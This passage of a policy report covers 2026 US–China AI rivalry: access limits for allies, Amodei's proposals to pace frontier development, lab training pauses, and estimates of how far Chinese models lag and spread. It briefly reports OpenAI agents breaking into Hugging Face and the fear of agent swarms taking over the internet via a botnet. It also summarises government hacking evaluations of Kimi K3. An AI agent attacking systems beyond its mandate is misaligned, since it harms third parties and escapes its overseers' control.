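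Three weeks without a chatbot is not a disaster, but no ally had done anything to lose access and none could appeal. Winter-Levy expects worse if progress speeds up and the best models stay far ahead of the cheap ones, a gap that the Carnegie article calls the "frontier premium". American security agencies would then have both a reason and the means to ration access. Governments have responded in several ways:

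- Some want to build national models of their own.
- Others argue for pooling money with neighbours to build models and hardware together.
- A third approach is to find something the American supply chain cannot do without and use it as leverage, which Winter-Levy considers valuable in nearly every future.
- For some, fast adoption of whatever is available seems likely to bring the biggest returns.

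Many governments have not made any serious move. South Korea had started before the cut-off, choosing five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Even in a country with excellent engineers, a leading company relied partly on Chinese weights in a project meant to build independence.

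An ally that fears a repeat of June has good reason to keep a Chinese model on its own machines as insurance. Anthropic has asked Washington to promote American AI abroad so that Chinese AI cannot gain a foothold, but Washington has now shown that it may cut off access to American AI.

### What Anthropic asks Washington for

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic called for more money to enforce chip export controls, and pointed to a prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers that smugglers had allegedly sent to China. It also supported closing the gap that lets Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign datacentres. In January the House had passed a bill to do this by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not.

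The official newspaper of China's science ministry replied in June. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* attributes three motives to the company: to look superior by belittling Chinese progress, to turn the US government against its competitors, and to win customers abroad. As evidence, the staff reporters cite Anthropic's prices, which they put at dozens of times DeepSeek's. They also mention job advertisements for geopolitical analysts offering up to $295,000 a year, and advise Anthropic to cut its prices instead.

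Anthropic's high prices do give it a reason to fear cheap rivals. But the article does not answer the claims about smuggling, distillation or surveillance, and a selfish motive would not make those claims false. Commercial fear also poorly explains why Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers and fought the Pentagon over two clauses in a contract.

Amodei has also proposed limits that would bind Anthropic itself. In June he asked for mandatory outside testing of the largest models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he asked for a law that would let the government stop a company from training a model as well as releasing one. The law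 would also impose a waiting period before a lab could use a much better model to help build the next.

The law Amodei proposed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would avoid the burden on small competitors that critics of regulation often fear. He opposed shielding companies from lawsuits and wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. The law would still suit a company that was ahead, since rules that slow everybody also protect the leader. Amodei also continued to ask for chip controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names the three bills Amodei supports: the MATCH Act, to bring allies' rules on chipmaking machines into line with America's; the AI Overwatch Act, to give Congress a say over chip sales; and the Chip Security Act, to make exported chips easier to track.

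### The proposal to pace the frontier

The November essay was a sequel to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and written that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his post. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

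His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the access that an employee would have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, while holding on to export controls.

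This policy uses the lead over China as a safety margin, and Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as that lead. He also wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The first two steps therefore cannot safely provide the time he thinks would help most. Getting that much time would require either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

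Beijing did not offer any. China's commerce ministry answered within two days, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei asked Washington in the same essay not to sell China chips or chipmaking machines. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Amodei's chip controls might work as such a threat if he were willing to trade them away, but he proposes to keep them while the two sides talk.

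Several rivals supported him the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk agreed within an hour, followed by Altman and, by evening, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chairman. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But they did not commit to a particular pace. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Altman expected progress to remain rapid, only slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg refused to coordinate, saying that each lab had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said no new laws were needed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella liked the idea of evaluators but did not want a handful of companies in control.

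Others doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objected to letting the industry police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was an attempt to capture the regulators. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, instead asked why the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer mattered.

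Washington's first response was hostile. Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that requiring tests before release and an owner who can recall a model would rule out American open-weight models. The administration's position then softened. By late November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that recommended embedded evaluators across the industry and to a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

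Competition law is a more practical obstacle, because rivals who agree to produce less are usually breaking it. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The labs were less united than the suit alleges. A few weeks after it was filed, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three rival proposals. The article predicted that agreement would be hard to reach.

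### Whether any lab has slowed down

No lab needs a waiver to slow down on its own, and by December two said they had done so. On 30 November OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model to finish safety and security work. It said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) ("On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman hits the brakes on superintelligence"). OpenAI may not have had a free choice, since its agents had attacked another company in July and governments were asking questions. But pausing training slows research directly, and it is not clear that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos did.

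Anthropic had announced its own measures about five hours earlier. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January or later. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its other steps include moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making models more capable.

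Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of the American lead as Amodei estimates it, which is close to his old example of a country two years ahead spending six months on safety. It is a much larger share of Anthropic's own lead, since he says the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models twice as fast as before, the company gave up about three months of progress at the old pace. The loss is probably smaller, because researchers can keep improving existing models while they wait to train a new one.

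The 14-day rule slows research very little, because researchers can still use the previous model during the wait. If the new model made their work a fifth faster, using the old one for 14 days would set them back by just over two days. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would set them back by only 10 to 15 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new plan, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

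Investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before and raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait. The rise means that Amodei was not defying his new shareholders, but it does not prove that the delay cost nothing, because investors may have been relieved that the company was taking a legal risk seriously. Amodei's critics in AI safety had also been getting louder. He described the voluntary steps as experiments that Anthropic might change.

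OpenAI complained on 30 November that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to the same standards. It had just published a measure that might help. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text before any further training, and lower is better. OpenAI's scores had fallen from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki conceding that publishing the scores shows competitors where the company stands. Rivals need that information to decide whether they can slow down without falling behind, and a lab that cared only about staying ahead would have kept it private.

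## How large the gap is, and how far Chinese models have spread

Amodei's plan lets democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China, so it requires an estimate of that lead. Several organisations have made one, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months. Supporters of diffusion need figures on how many people and businesses use Chinese models and what they use them for. Those figures are scarcer and easier to misread.

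### How to count a lag in months

To estimate a lag, an evaluator gives American and Chinese models the same tests and combines each model's results into one score. The lag is the time since an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) scores models using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students. It assumes that every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the passes and failures, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

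In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, which had come out a day before V4, 1,260. Every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 solves half the time. CAISI found that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5 and put it about eight months behind.

Epoch AI has its own index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

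Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models, since almost all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But Epoch AI used a generous rule, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

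The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 on 18 November. Kimi was eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, or five counting from when Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi's score. Epoch AI uses the second method, while CAISI uses the first when it compares V4 with GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference between their estimates.

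Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, and a one-month difference is too small to base policy on.

### The estimates for 2026

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was closer to the frontier than V4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about level overall with GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require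 a model to plan over many steps.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and many people decided that the gap had almost closed. K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the text rankings of the testing site Arena and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute arguing that China had caught up. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert more cautiously put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) put it at four months at least, with a median guess of six. He thought K3 was "somewhat distilled" and probably better at benchmarks than at real work.

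| Estimate | Chinese or open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model each day | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open model each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months in hacking |
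| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3–5 months |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The trend is unclear. AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking, but Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models had grown slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Two months later, the same site's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. All these figures are well below the 12 to 19 months by which Chinese labs would have trailed by October if they had kept to their old pace while American labs accelerated as much as METR's measurements suggest.

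Mowshowitz added that the gap between the two sides had shrunk in months, but that "the months are denser now", so each month represents a larger difference in ability.

### Kimi K3 as a hacker

A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American governments' AI testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of their tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The best American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never reached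 it.

The other test is a simulated company network that an attacker has to break through in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six or seven out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and its builders had deliberately left a path through it.

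The gap matters less to an ordinary criminal than to a spy agency. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which public users cannot do. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Someone without special access may therefore get more help from K3 than from a much better American model that refuses.

These results are also based on less evidence than the eight-month estimate for V4. K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, and CAISI's two July reports give different scores for GLM-5.2 on that test, 21% and 24%.

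The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at this. That is plausible, since a model trained on the answers of public American models will learn little about writing attacks if those models refuse to write them. Hacking scores may also become a worse guide to the general ability of Chinese models, now that Moonshot has deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro at hacking.

### What the tests miss

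Some tests have become too easy to separate the models. On each of CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both scored at least 95%, and GLM-5.2 was ahead on one. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. An average made up mostly of tests like the mathematics ones would show a tiny gap even if the leading model were far ahead.

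Newspapers often quote the gap as a percentage, but nobody can convert that into months without knowing how fast scores rise on the same tests. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its number from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

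Labs also choose which results to publish. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 matched American models about two months old, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two were not public, so labs could not easily train on those two. However, outsiders cannot check the private tests, and CAISI is not a disinterested judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. Bias is a less likely explanation for CAISI's larger estimate because AISI, which belongs to a different government, also found Chinese models clearly behind.

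CAISI compared only publicly released models to reach its eight-month estimate of the gap, but American labs hold back some of their best models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 38%. Epoch AI acknowledges that unreleased models may make its own estimates of the gap too short.

Distillation also affects how far behind Chinese models would be if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from Chinese chips, talent and data, and those that come from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models to do the work.

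Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and American labs pause for six months. If all Chinese progress were homegrown, China would catch up. If half of it came from new American models, the lag would shrink only to three months, because there would be no new models to copy. Nobody knows the true share, and Chinese labs could keep using smuggled chips during a pause. But if the American share is large, a pause combined with a crackdown on distillation would shrink the American lead by less than the lag alone implies.

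### Counting the spread

American policy has bet on frontier models. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that this strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The evidence for this comes from several counts, none of which measures how much useful work people do with the models.

Downloads are the most quoted measure of how far models have spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of those from American developers at 15.8%. The rest were models from developers elsewhere and from individuals and groups with no clear home country. Downloads don't directly measure use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times,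 while a company that downloads a model once can serve a million customers with it. The count also favours small models that run on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's Qwen family has many of these.

Derivative models, which people make by training a published model further, are better evidence that developers are building something. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. But one hobbyist can publish dozens, and most derivatives probably have few users.

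OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2025), its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Chinese open models' share of the site's weekly tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year. Early in 2026, Chinese newspapers celebrated weeks in which Chinese models had overtaken American ones on the site.

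Because Chinese models are cheaper, their share of tokens overstates their share of spending. *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation, found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter. At that price difference, 30% of the tokens would account for about 2.5% of spending. If Chinese models were only five times cheaper, they would account for about 8%. Low prices also encourage people to use more tokens, for instance by having an agent try a task ten times. And OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to switch between models, while large companies mostly buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

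V4's price advantage also depends on which model it is compared with. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI compared V4 with the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50.

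American companies use Chinese models. Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor admitted that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, after a user noticed. Official counts would probably not have included this use of Kimi, because Cursor's customers thought they were using an American product.

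Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 20% to 30% of the startups he saw used open models, and that 80% of those used Chinese ones. By that estimate, 16% to 24% of the startups he saw used Chinese models. The 80% figure is widely repeated as the share of all American startups that use them.

Good surveys of firms in developing countries are hard to find. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. DeepSeek was also widely used in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. Microsoft's figures cover chatbot users, not businesses, and in the restricted countries they may mostly reflect a lack of alternatives.

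Governments are adopting Chinese models too. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for a new version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, after building earlier versions on American models.

### AI Plus, and use inside China

Ding's theory is that a country gains from spreading a technology through its own economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for spreading AI in a plan called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for smart devices and AI agents to pass a 70% "penetration rate" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

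The plan doesn't define the penetration rate. If a phone with a built-in AI assistant counts as a smart device, China could reach 70% without any factory changing how it works. Local officials whose careers depend on meeting targets will have a strong incentive to use a broad definition.

Estimates of actual use disagree widely:

- China's official internet agency, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population.
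- Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. It works from data that its own products collect, which are probably a poor guide to China.
- In a Pew survey in early 2025, 34% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT.

If CNNIC is right, Chinese people use AI about as much as Americans do, and if Microsoft is right they use it much less.

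The business figures are even harder to compare. According to the market researcher IDC, the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American businesses were using AI at the end of 2025, after widening a survey question that had previously produced a figure of about 10%. But the Census Bureau surveys firms of every size, while surveys of industrial companies usually reach large ones, so a Chinese survey that included very small firms would give a much lower figure.

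China's National Data Administration also reported that the country used over 30 trillion tokens a day by June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. But Google said in July 2025 that it alone was processing more than 980 trillion a month, or about 32 trillion a day. If China had chosen diffusion over a lead and done it well, one would expect it to be ahead at using AI, and the 2025 figures give no good reason to think it was. They better fit Ding's older worry about a "diffusion deficit". China's published models may still have spread more successfully abroad than AI has spread through China's own businesses.

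### Independence or a new dependence

The *Red Lines* report says that cheap, open-weight Chinese models have created "structural dependence" among their users and have entered manufacturing, energy and the car industry. It wants the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation saw the spread of these models as a liberation. They argue that America has used its control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, for instance against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that Chinese models could help break that control.

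Both sides assume that a supplier gains power over its customers. DeepSeek does gain power over firms that pay for its API, but firms that hold the weights are protected from losing access.

This protection is weaker for the largest models, because few users can run them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding the model in memory would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A company in Kenya that rents those chips from an American cloud provider to run K3 depends on both that provider and a Chinese developer, although it can move the same weights to a different host.

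Users who have a model's weights still depend on someone else for the next model. A frozen model falls behind the frontier by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This lag hardly matters for sorting customer complaints, but it would matter a great deal for defending a network against newer attackers.

Users can switch suppliers, as Singapore did, as long as several labs publish good models. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier, so users don't have to rely on DeepSeek or Alibaba alone. But these companies all answer to the same government, which has drafted export controls that it could tighten. The fallback would be American and European open models, which are weaker.

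The weights also reflect their makers' politics. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims roughly four times as often as American models did. Users can train much of this out if they notice it, but a ministry that uses a model to summarise foreign news may not notice.

If Beijing stopped its labs from publishing their models, foreign users would keep the ones they had already downloaded. America's allies were worse off last June, when they lost all access to Anthropic's newest models.
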